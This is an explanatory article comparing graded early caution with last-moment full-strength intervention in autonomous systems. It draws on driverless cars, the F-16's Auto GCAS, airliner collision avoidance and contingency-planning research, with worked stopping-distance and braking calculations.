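# Graded Early Caution or Last-Moment Action: How Autonomous Systems Respond to Uncertainty

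## The choice: slow a little now, or wait and brake hard

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each step. It acts on incomplete information, because sensors have limited range, objects block one another, and other road users' intentions can't be seen. It therefore often has evidence of a possible danger well before it can confirm one. Its designers must decide whether it should respond early and mildly to a danger that may not exist, or hold its course until the evidence is strong and then respond as hard as it can. Control engineers, roboticists and decision theorists have studied this problem and disagree about the answer, partly because it depends on quantities that vary between machines and situations.

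A driverless car is travelling at 11 m/s, about 25 mph, towards a double-parked van tall enough to hide a child. Usually nobody is behind it. Slowing for every such van would delay passengers and back up traffic, but if the car never slows, sooner or later a child will run out too close for braking to help. Regulators are still considering how much caution such a scene calls for. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether a driverless car in Santa Monica had "exercised appropriate caution". An AI agent faces a similar choice when it must decide whether to carry on with a task or hand a decision to a human, which is known as escalation.

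### Belief and response

The van blocks the view of the car's sensors, which is called an occlusion. While the view is blocked, the car can have only a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world and updates as it observes. Only two states matter here, a child about to run out and no child. The probability of a child might start at one in a thousand, jump when a camera detects feet under the van, and fall towards zero as the car draws level and the space behind the van comes into view.

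*Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes acting under partial information as two stages. The system infers what is probably true, then weighs the possible consequences of each action and picks one. Two cars with the same beliefs about the van can therefore behave quite differently.

One of them might use graded action, a response that gets stronger as the probability and size of the possible harm increase. It would ease off slightly when the chance of harm was one in a thousand and slow to a crawl when it was one in ten. The other might use binary action, which means doing nothing until the risk crosses a threshold and then responding at full strength. Binary action appears in UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2021 as the first global rules for approving automated driving systems. The regulation uses models of a human driver who either does nothing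 or brakes fully to separate the crashes a system must avoid from those it can only soften. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper from the European Commission's research service, argues that these models leave out the gentle braking that defensive drivers do in anticipation. When the researchers also modelled that habit, they found fewer unpreventable scenarios. Whether a crash counts as unavoidable therefore depends partly on what we assume the driver was doing before the emergency began.

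European law now requires graded action in one narrow setting. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), cars that park themselves must adapt their speed "in an anticipatory manner".

### How far the car travels before it stops

A car's stopping distance has two parts. The car first covers some ground at its old speed while the system detects the hazard and the brakes engage, and then covers more while it slows. For speed v and braking deceleration a,

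stopping distance = v × delay + v²/(2a).

Suppose a car brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², after a half-second delay. From 11 m/s, it travels 5.5 m during the delay and 8.6 m while braking, about 14.1 m in all. From 7 m/s (16 mph), it travels 3.5 m in each phase, 7.0 m in all. Cutting the speed by a little over a third halves the stopping distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

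Now let the child appear 10 m ahead. The slower car stops with 3 m to spare. The faster one has only 4.5 m left when its brakes engage, and it hits the child at √(11² − 2 × 7 × 4.5), or about 7.6 m/s. That is faster than the slower car was travelling before it braked at all. The speeds in between are instructive too:

| Approach speed | Stopping distance | Speed at impact, child 10 m ahead | Time to cover 40 m |
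|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s | 14.1 m | 7.6 m/s | 3.6 s |
| 10 m/s | 12.1 m | 5.5 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 9 m/s | 10.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 4.4 s |
| 7 m/s | 7.0 m | no impact | 5.7 s |

Driving 40 m at the lower speed therefore takes about two seconds longer, and even a partial reduction in speed makes a collision considerably less severe. Reversing the calculation gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance s. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive this speed as √(delay² × a² + 2as) − delay × a. For 10 m and the values above, it is 8.8 m/s, just under 20 mph.

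These results depend heavily on the half-second delay. Graubohm and colleagues allow a full second from first detection to the brakes taking hold, and assume braking at 6.5 m/s². With those values, the car doing 11 m/s reaches the child before it begins to slow, and the car doing 7 m/s also fails to stop in time, though it hits the child at only about 3 m/s. Human drivers may be slower still. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, from the British road-safety charity Brake, puts average thinking time at 1.5 seconds, more than double the 0.67 seconds in the official Highway Code. In 1.5 seconds, a driver doing 7 m/s travels 10.5 m before braking.

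Traffic rules give only partial help. The Highway Code's *Control of the vehicle rules 117 to 126* includes the instruction to drive at a speed that lets you "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". Read literally, that allows 11 m/s past the van, since the lane is visibly empty for a long way ahead and the child would come from the side. A separate rule is to slow down around children, but it doesn't specify by how much.

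Treating every hidden space as occupied doesn't work either. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car that limited its speed so that it could stop for a pedestrian stepping out at 1.6 m/s from behind any parked vehicle. On a narrow street with three parked recreational vehicles and a gap of about a third of a metre, the car dropped below walking pace at each one. The stretch took 29.1 seconds, compared with 16.8 with no allowance for hidden pedestrians. With the most pessimistic assumptions about brakes, reactions and running speed, it took 76 seconds. The researchers deliberately chose a hard case, and a wider gap would shorten the delay considerably. Still, the rule ignores how likely a pedestrian is, so the car slows as much for a van on a deserted road at dawn as for one outside a school at drop-off time.

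### The last safe moment

The last safe moment for any hazard is the latest time at which the strongest available action still prevents the harm. For the car, it comes when the distance to the child's path equals the stopping distance. Engineers often express such limits as time to collision, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as the time left before a collision if speeds stay the same. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the time to collision at the last safe moment, delay + v/(2a), which is 1.3 seconds at 11 m/s and 1.0 second at 7 m/s. A faster car therefore has to start braking with more time left before the collision, and it also reaches the child's path sooner.

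Suppose the car is 40 m from the place where a child might cross. If it holds 11 m/s, it can wait at most 2.4 seconds before braking hard. If it instead slows immediately at a mild 2 m/s², it reaches 7 m/s after two seconds and 18 m, and can then hold that speed for another 2.1 seconds before it must brake hard. Slowing early gives the car 4.1 seconds instead of 2.4 before it must brake hard, but delays it by about a second and a half if the road turns out to be empty.

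The value of those extra 1.8 seconds depends on what the car learns in them. The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to be if we learn something before making it. If the gap behind the van comes into view during the extra time, the car can brake hard for a real child or speed up again on an empty road. If the view stays blocked, the car reaches its new deadline knowing no more than before, but moving more slowly. Slowing early can therefore make it possible to decide later.

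At the higher speed, waiting to decide may not work at all. If the van hides the child until the car is 10 m away, a car doing 11 m/s passed its last safe moment 4.1 m earlier, nearly 0.4 seconds before the child became visible. A better camera or classifier would not help, because the child is still hidden at that point. At 7 m/s, the last safe moment comes 3 m after the child first becomes visible, so a prompt reaction is enough.

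Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a similar problem, in which a car approaches the crest of a hill at 14 m/s and another vehicle may be stopped just beyond it. They compared three versions of a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The first considered only visible objects, so the car kept its speed and could not stop in time when the vehicle came into view. The second added a safety filter, which overrides the planner only when safety would otherwise be lost. The filter triggered an emergency stop about two seconds in. The car stopped in time, but it braked just as hard when the road beyond the crest was empty, then accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again. The third version slowed the car before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene, and the car could still stop if the vehicle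 was there.

The simulation covered a single road and assumed perfect detection of everything in view, so it provides little evidence about how often real cars would do better. It does show that waiting until the last moment does not necessarily reduce false alarms, which are interventions against hazards that were not there (in aviation, nuisance activations). When the possible hazard stays hidden until that moment, the system gains no new evidence by waiting and still responds to the false alarm with a hard stop.

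### Three positions and what divides them

Some would have a system operate normally while the evidence of harm is weak, then act at full strength once harm is nearly certain or at the last safe moment. Others would have it slow gradually as soon as harm becomes plausible, and adjust as its estimate of the risk changes. A third camp rejects gradual slowing as a compromise, and would have the system determine which situation it is in, then commit fully to the action that suits it.

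The best-known statement of the third position comes from outside engineering. In *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed*, Anna Salamon (2016) recalls driving down a long road to a hotel. When she began to suspect she had passed it, she kept going in the same direction at 30 mph instead of 60. This wasted time if the hotel was ahead and still took her farther away if it was behind. In the case of the van, her advice might mean pausing where the sensors can see around it, then driving on at normal speed.

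Whether a half-measure makes sense depends first on whether it brings part of the benefit of the full measure. In the table above, slowing partway does this because every metre per second the car sheds reduces the impact. On Salamon's road, one direction is right and the other wrong, and driving at half speed doesn't correct the direction unless going slowly helps the driver spot a landmark.

Slowing early also causes delay when there is no hazard, and the rarer the hazard, the more delay there is for each collision prevented. Suppose a child runs out from behind one van in a thousand, always at the 10 m of the example. Slowing to 7 m/s for every van then adds about 35 minutes of travel for each collision it prevents, a delay few people would refuse. At one van in a million, the same policy adds 24 days. Hard stops, on the other hand, jolt passengers and startle the drivers behind. Caution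 can even defeat the purpose of the trip. Cooke and colleagues describe a car that keeps such wide gaps on the highway that it skips every exit and never reaches the airport.

All of this arithmetic uses the system's own probabilities, which may be wrong. When a well-calibrated system is 90 percent sure, it is right about 90 percent of the time. Cooke and colleagues point out that neural networks that produce their probabilities in a single pass tend to be overconfident. This is especially serious for a system that acts at a threshold. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 0.95 as an illustrative level at which a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled, and they make acting on it conditional on calibration. If the stated 95 percent is really 80, the planner is wrong one time in five when it allowed for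 one in twenty. Bad probabilities affect a graded response too, but a small error in the belief usually produces a small error in speed, while near a threshold it can make the difference between no braking and full braking.

The remaining disagreement is over whether information will arrive in time. If a pedestrian is standing in plain view at the curb, the car can observe them for several seconds before it has to commit, so it loses little by waiting. But it can't detect the child behind the van until 10 m away, and whether that is soon enough depends on the speed it set earlier, when it had the least information.

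## The case for waiting, then acting at full strength

Engineers who favour waiting can point to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, software that has saved lives by waiting. It takes control of a fighter jet just before the jet would hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, and the Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

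Fighter pilots also dive at the ground on purpose, to attack targets or to practise. A steep dive is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong, and a system that eased the nose up in every steep dive would make the aircraft useless for ground attack.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system must never lose control of the aircraft or exceed what the aircraft and pilot can withstand. The second, which also ranks above avoiding the ground, means that it must leave the pilot free to fly low, fire at ground targets and keep close formation.

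This order limits when the system acts. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation of an open-source version, explains that the software turns itself off if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also forbid automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and after a failure in any supporting subsystem. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off. The designers thus accept some crashes that a system that intervened more readily would have prevented.

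They accept them because pilots can switch the system off. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traces the system's 30-year development and reports a survey of 15 of its engineers. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they gave so many nuisance warnings that pilots turned them off. A Defense Department analysis in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems. A system that prevents 98 percent of crashes while it is on, but that pilots switch off for a third of their flying, would prevent only about 65 percent overall, far fewer than one that prevents 90 percent and stays on.

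Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that avoiding false alarms did more than anything else to win the pilots' trust. The sample is small and unusual, but the pilots' answers fit what happened with the warning systems.

To find out how early is too early, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that a recovery had to be "aggressive", using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and "timely", starting no more than about 1.5 seconds before the point where an aggressive recovery would just miss the ground. The engineers call this interval the nuisance budget, and it has to cover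 every error in the terrain map, the navigation and the model of the recovery.

The two criteria are closely connected, as a rough calculation shows. A jet that pulls out of a dive at constant speed v, with its wings level and a load of n times gravity, loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where γ is the dive angle. Take a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s. A 5g pull needs 288 m. The jet is descending at 141 m/s, so the nuisance budget adds 212 m, and an acceptable recovery can start anywhere between 500 m and 288 m above the ground. A gentler 3g pull needs 557 m. It would have to start while the pilot still considered intervention a nuisance. (These figures ignore the time the jet needs to roll upright and build up the load.) In this dive, a milder response can't meet the pilots' standard and also miss the ground.

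### How the system decides when to act

Niedober and colleagues describe a cycle that the software repeats throughout the flight. It uses inertial navigation to locate the aircraft over a digital terrain map, projects the aircraft's trajectory, and compares that trajectory with a profile of the nearby terrain extracted from the map. If the trajectory comes too close to the terrain, the software performs the recovery and gives back control as soon as the danger has passed.

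Crucially, the system predicts where the aircraft would go if a recovery began now, as Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) explain in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*. While that recovery would still clear the terrain by a set buffer, the system does nothing, however steep the dive. When the predicted clearance is about to fall below the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5g. Altunkaya and Özkol formally define a nuisance-free recovery as one in which the aircraft's minimum height above the terrain exactly equals the buffer and at least one control stays at its limit until the aircraft reaches that minimum.

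The system relies on delay rather than estimating whether the pilot is conscious. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. By then, a pilot who was going to pull up should already have pulled up, so the pilot's inaction is strong evidence of trouble.

The pilot does get some notice from two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move towards each other as the moment of intervention approaches. The test pilots liked this, although Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

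### Saves and failures

Before the system entered service, Air Force testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. Lockheed Martin now credits it with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same totals when announcing that Israel would buy the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

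In one save that Shapiro describes, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor could only call "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed. Because the pilot was unconscious, it's fairly clear that he would have crashed without the system. It's harder to be sure in cases such as the system's first save, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack, though Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it acted split seconds before impact.

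The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no such crash since the system was installed. But in April 2018, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team hit the ground in Nevada after its pilot blacked out for about five seconds. The executive summary of the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* doesn't mention Auto GCAS, so the crash isn't evidence that the system malfunctioned, but it does mean that a count of zero depends on which aircraft and crashes are included.

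A clearer failure came in South Korea in May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) recounts how an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off into cloud. Its inertial navigation, horizon display and Auto GCAS failed in quick succession. The pilot could no longer tell which way was up and ejected at 710 feet. Because Auto GCAS relies on inertial navigation, the same fault can disable both the pilot's instruments and the safeguard meant for a disoriented pilot.

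The approach doesn't transfer easily to other aircraft either. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA version tuned for light aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. On recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, however, it activated unnecessarily in over 30 percent of them, especially around airports, where aircraft descend to land. Pilots would probably turn such a system off. A fighter can always pull up, but light aircraft climb poorly, so their version also has to choose between a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side.

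### Emergency brakes in cars

Automatic emergency braking applies similar reasoning to a car with a human driver. Its sensors measure the distance to the object ahead and how quickly that distance is shrinking, and the system brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold. Simple systems do nothing before that point, while more elaborate ones sound a warning first and may brake partially before braking fully.

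IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking* reports that a journalist who tried the technology at the 2013 Frankfurt Motor Show was struck most by how late the car braked, like a teenager testing his or her reflexes. A manager at the parts supplier Valeo explained that carmakers were delaying the braking to win drivers' trust. Testers did not necessarily want gentler braking. The German auto club ADAC, for example, took points off a BMW for braking only partially after its warning.

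Another reason to brake late is that a driver closing on a stopped car may be about to steer around it. Suppose the driver must move 2 m sideways, and the tyres can provide 7 m/s² of either braking or sideways acceleration. Ignoring delays, the swerve takes √(2 × 2/7), or about 0.76 seconds, at any speed. Braking to a stop requires a time to collision of v/(2 × 7), which is 0.79 seconds at 11 m/s but 2.1 seconds at 30 m/s. The last chances to brake and to swerve therefore nearly coincide in town, but on a highway a driver can still swerve more than a second after it is too late to stop.

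A system that never overrides a driver who could still swerve must therefore wait until 0.76 seconds before impact. At 30 m/s, this leaves about 23 m for braking, and the car still hits the obstacle at 24 m/s. Designers must either override some drivers who have the situation under control or accept that the system will only make the crash less severe. This problem largely disappears for a car with no driver, because the software's own plan determines whether the car will swerve.

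### Warnings and commands in airliners

Airliners use a more graded scheme. Their collision avoidance system, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and estimates the time until the closest approach. It first alerts the pilots to a converging aircraft so that they can look for it. If the two aircraft keep converging, it commands a climb or a descent, and coordinates with the other aircraft's system so that they don't both climb or both descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the command has to come early enough for them to react. In questionnaires from the early 1990s, pilots reported deliberately not following the command in about a quarter of cases.

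ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, explicitly penalizes alerts. Its engineers model how two aircraft are likely to move, assign a large penalty to a near collision and a much smaller one to an alert, and compute in advance the action with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. If the penalty were 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point, compared with waiting a moment and deciding again. Raising the penalty for alerts makes the system issue fewer of them, and issue them later. Auto GCAS handles the same trade-off with a fixed limit of 1.5 seconds, regardless of how much safety an earlier recovery might add.

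Fighters also have a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and it resembles Auto GCAS more than TCAS II. AFRL describes a version that combines ground and mid-air protection and manoeuvres at the last possible instant, so that pilots can still practise close combat at full intensity. An alert tens of seconds ahead seldom interrupts airliners, because they normally stay miles apart, but it would often interrupt fighters in training, which pass close to one another all the time. A system can act earlier without becoming a nuisance if normal operation rarely comes near the hazard.

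### Safety filters and the boundary of the safe set

Control theory gives the last-moment policy a general form in the safety filter, which Nyberg and colleagues used at the hill crest. The ordinary controller, whose actions the filter lets through or overrides, may be a human or a neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* describes this arrangement as the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks for controlling aircraft, because engineers can verify the filter even if they can't prove much about the network. (Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.)

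The filter needs a set of states from which it can always keep the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states in which no accident has happened yet. A car 5 m from a wall at 11 m/s has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The standard condition, given by Zheng and colleagues, is control invariance: a set S is control-invariant if, for every state x in S, some available action u leads to a next state f(x, u) that is also in S. For a car approaching a fixed obstacle at distance d, the largest such set contains the states where d is at least the stopping distance, and the last safe moment to act is when the car reaches the boundary of this set.

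As long as the state is inside the set, at least one action will keep it there, so the filter can let the ordinary controller continue without any loss of safety. Once the state reaches the boundary, the filter must apply an action that keeps it from crossing, which for the car means full braking. Intervening earlier would restrict the controller without preventing any more accidents. This proves the case for waiting, provided the engineers have computed the right set.

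Control barrier functions offer a more gradual way to stay inside it. Engineers define a function b that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, then require that b never shrink faster than a rate proportional to its own size. In the car example, ignoring the delay, b can be the spare distance d − v²/(2a). When the car brakes at u, this distance shrinks at a rate of v(1 − u/a). Requiring that the rate not exceed αb, where α is a constant the engineers choose, gives

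u ≥ a(1 − αb/v).

At 11 m/s, with a maximum braking of 7 m/s², the formula requires the following braking:

| Spare distance b | Filter at the boundary only | Barrier function, α = 5 per second | Barrier function, α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | none | none | none |
| 5.5 m | none | none | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1.1 m | none | 3.5 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| 0 m | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

A small α makes the car brake early and progressively, and a very large one brings back the last-moment filter, so one number can set how gentle or abrupt the intervention is. But the formula takes into account only how close the car is to the boundary, and leaves out the probability that the obstacle exists. If the software treats a doubtful obstacle as real, the car brakes as it would for a certain one, so this is not yet graded action in the full sense.

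Altunkaya and Özkol used barrier functions to make recoveries come late and at full strength, because easing the nose up early would be a nuisance by the pilots' criteria. They did this by adjusting the function's behaviour to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed. In simulation, their design saved an F-16 model in 849 of 850 random dives. It needs only the aircraft's current state, so it avoids the heavy computation of predicting a trajectory. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) later used barrier functions on a real aircraft, the VISTA F-16 test jet.

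### Which assumptions fail for a driverless car

Auto GCAS works with an unusually well-understood hazard. The ground is mapped and doesn't move, so the software has its location long before the aircraft gets close. The remaining uncertainty is about what the pilot will do next, and waiting resolves it. For the car approaching the double-parked van, the uncertainty is about the hazard itself, and waiting may not resolve it until the child steps out. Zheng and colleagues make this distinction the dividing line in their survey. Methods that react to a hazard assume that the situation has already been identified or can be inferred reliably.

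The last safe moment is also harder to calculate on a road. Engineers know what an F-16 can do at a given speed and altitude, and they measured how much error their budget allowed. A car's braking depends on water, ice, tyres and load. If the filter assumes the car can brake at 7 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3.5, the true stopping distance from 11 m/s is 22.8 m instead of 14.1 m. A car that starts braking 14.1 m from an obstacle then hits it at 7.8 m/s, even under full braking. Engineers can have the filter always assume a wet road, but it then intervenes much too early on a dry one.

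The argument also relies on a competent controller that the filter only occasionally has to correct. Fighter pilots avoid the ground without help on nearly every flight, but Zheng and colleagues note that a highly automated car has no human to fall back on. Its ordinary controller is a planner that may share its cameras, radar and object detector with the filter. If they share a detector and it misses a pedestrian, neither will react. In South Korea, one electrical fault similarly disabled both the pilot's instruments and Auto GCAS. Separate sensors would help with shared failures, but they could not see through the van either.

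Slowing down before a crash reduces the harm in some cases much more than in others. A jet that hits a mountain at 190 m/s instead of 200 is still destroyed, so a slightly slower dive has almost no value unless it leads to a full recovery. But a car that hits a child at 5 m/s instead of 8 does much less harm. The proof above includes only whether an accident happens, so it omits this benefit of slowing down.

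The nuisance argument still partly applies to driverless cars. They have no pilot to switch the filter off, but their developers can suppress interventions they consider excessive, as Uber did with a built-in delay before hard braking. False alarms are also still a problem for passengers and for the driver behind, who may have no time to stop, whereas a jet that pulls up unnecessarily usually does so into empty sky.

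Last-moment filters still suit some of the hazards a driverless car faces. A stationary truck in plain view on a dry road presents conditions close to those Auto GCAS works in, and so does a detected sensor failure. Zheng and colleagues found that engineers mostly handle internal faults like sensor failures by switching to a fallback when the fault appears, but increasingly plan ahead for uncertain behaviour by other road users. The researchers see the two methods as complementary, with a planner that allows for several possible futures and a filter that checks the planner's commands.

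The van is still difficult for a filter on its own, because the filter must treat the hidden space as either empty or occupied. If it assumes the space is empty, a car doing 11 m/s is well inside the safe set until the child appears 10 m ahead, and is then outside it, although the car's speed and position haven't changed. If it assumes the space is occupied, the safe set shrinks and the car slows for every van, as in the street simulation by Graubohm and colleagues.

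## The case for slowing early while both outcomes remain possible

As a driverless car approaches the van, its planner can work out what the car would do if the space behind the van is empty and what it would do if the space is occupied, then choose a speed that leaves both options open. The result is a contingency plan, which has a shared first part and a separate continuation for each possibility. If one of those continuations would be impossible from full speed, the plan makes the car slow down before its sensors can show whether it needs to.

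Zheng and colleagues call the events that such plans prepare for "known unknowns". When engineers design the car, they know that a pedestrian may step out or a driver may cut in, but not when this will happen or how likely it is. Reactive methods, such as safety filters, depend on information about what the driver is doing, whereas proactive methods plan while it is still unclear whether the driver will cut in.

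The choice between proactive and reactive planning doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. A driver who hasn't yet committed calls for proactive planning, whether the chance of cutting in is 20 percent or 80 percent. But if it were certain that a lane would stay clear for two seconds and then fill up, a reactive method would be enough, because there would be nothing left to find out.

### One plan with several endings

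Many of these planners use model predictive control. The software simulates the next few seconds, finds the cheapest safe sequence of actions, carries out only the first action, and then starts again with fresh sensor readings. Ordinary model predictive control works with a single prediction of what everyone else will do. The branching version works with a tree of predictions, one branch for each possible outcome, and chooses actions for all the branches at once. In a simplified form of the notation that Zheng and colleagues use, it minimizes

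Σ over branches b of w(b) × [c(b, 1) + c(b, 2) + … + c(b, N) + V(b)].

Here w(b) is the weight of branch b, usually its probability. The cost of step k on that branch, for instance for hard braking or lost time, is c(b, k), and V(b) is a cost that depends on where the branch ends. The car must obey the laws of motion on every branch and stay out of collisions on every branch, including the improbable ones. A further constraint ties the branches together. If u(b, k) is the action at step k on branch b, then

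u(b, k) = u(b′, k) for every step k before τ(b, b′),

where τ(b, b′) is the branching time, the moment at which the car will be able to tell the two branches apart. Without this constraint, the cheapest solution would be to brake from the start on the branch where a child runs out and to hold full speed on the branch where nobody does. No car could follow that plan, because it would have to know already which branch it was on.

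Halving the probability of a branch halves what its discomfort and delay add to the total, but the car must still avoid a collision in that branch. This safety constraint applies only until the end of the plan, so a branch could end without a collision but at a speed that made one inevitable a moment later. Zheng and colleagues therefore require every branch to end in a control-invariant set, where a safety filter can always keep the car safe.

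### The other car yields, or it doesn't

In *RACP*, a paper on risk-aware contingency planning, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a junction. A driverless car is going straight on, and an oncoming driver may either wait for it or turn left across its path. Suppose the car is travelling at 11 m/s, is 30 m from the point where the paths cross, and can brake at up to 7 m/s² without delay. Suppose also that the other driver's intention will become clear in two seconds. The only choice in the shared part of the plan is then u, how hard the car brakes during those two seconds.

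At the end of them the car is doing 11 − 2u and has 8 + 2u metres left. If the other driver turns, stopping in that distance takes braking of

(11 − 2u)² / (2 × (8 + 2u)).

With u = 0 this comes to 7.6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, and with u = 0.13 it comes to exactly 7 m/s², their limit. The safety constraint therefore requires the car to brake very slightly even if the other driver is almost certain to yield.

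How much more it should brake depends on the costs. A common choice is to charge for the square of the acceleration, added up over time, so that braking twice as hard for the same time costs four times as much. The first two seconds then cost 2u². If the other driver yields, regaining the lost speed over the next two seconds costs another 2u². If the driver turns, the stop costs (11 − 2u)³ / (2 × (8 + 2u)). Weighting these by the probability p that the driver turns gives a total of

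2u² + (1 − p) × 2u² + p × (11 − 2u)³ / (2 × (8 + 2u)).

The braking that minimizes this total, subject to the safety constraint, is as follows:

| Probability that the driver turns | Braking in the first two seconds | Braking afterwards if the driver turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.13 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² |
| 10 percent | 0.57 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| 50 percent | 1.6 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |

This is graded action, although nobody programmed the planner to respond gradually. It happens because the first bit of braking adds little cost and considerably reduces the cost of a later emergency stop. At a probability of 10 percent, early braking adds 1.2 units of cost on average and saves 3.1. The safety constraint determines the braking only in the top row, where minimizing cost alone would give 0.08 m/s². If the cost function also included a fixed penalty for each second of delay, the planner would brake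 less at every probability, and if the turn were unlikely enough, it would brake only as much as the safety constraint requires.

Other planners would handle the same junction differently. With a 10 percent chance that the driver doesn't yield, one might follow the most likely prediction, that the driver yields, and hold its speed. Another might guard against the worst case throughout and brake steadily to stop before the crossing point whatever the driver does.

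| Planner | Speed after two seconds | If the driver yields | If the driver turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely prediction | 11 m/s | no time lost | brakes at 7 m/s², reaches the crossing point at 3 m/s |
| Worst case throughout | 7.0 m/s | loses 0.7 s | keeps braking at 2.0 m/s² and stops |
| Contingency plan | 9.9 m/s | loses 0.2 s | brakes at 5.3 m/s² and stops |

All three planners come from the same optimization. Keeping only the most likely branch gives the planner that follows the most likely prediction. Moving the branching time past the end of the plan, so that the branches never separate, gives the planner that guards against the worst case. Only the contingency planner assumes that more information will arrive soon.

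Mustafa and colleagues compared the three kinds of planner in 100 simulated runs at a T-junction with two other cars. The worst-case planner had no collisions and averaged 6.1 m/s. The planner that followed the most likely prediction averaged 7.4 m/s but collided in about 4 percent of runs. The contingency planner averaged 7.0 m/s without a collision. In a separate overtaking test, the worst-case planner never overtook, because no single path was safe against everything the other car might do.

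When the contingency planner had to give way at the junction, however, it braked later and harder than the worst-case planner and stopped closer to the other cars. Its peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s², compared with 1.2 m/s² for the worst-case planner. In the worked example, it also brakes less than the worst-case planner at first and harder afterwards. Contingency planning supports slowing earlier than a car that trusts its best guess would, but less than the worst outcome would require.

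Mustafa and colleagues' planner updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the car approaches. It multiplies the probability of each intention by how well that intention explains the other car's latest movement, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the oncoming car drifts towards the centre line, and a driver who means to turn is nine times as likely to do this as one who doesn't. A 10 percent probability of turning becomes 50 percent, and in a new plan from the same position, the best early braking would rise from 0.57 to 1.6 m/s². With updating switched off, the car covered 86 m at the T-junction instead of 91 m, because it took longer to rule out manoeuvres that the other drivers weren't making.

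### Moving forward to find out

An autonomous vehicle can sometimes keep both outcomes open by moving forward instead of slowing down. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) considers a driverless car that wants to turn left across an oncoming car. If it must commit to a fixed sequence of actions, the best one is to wait outside the junction until the other car has passed. A contingency planner can instead choose a policy, a rule that sets each action according to what the car has observed by then. The best policy is to edge into the junction, see whether the other driver gives way, and then either complete the turn or wait.

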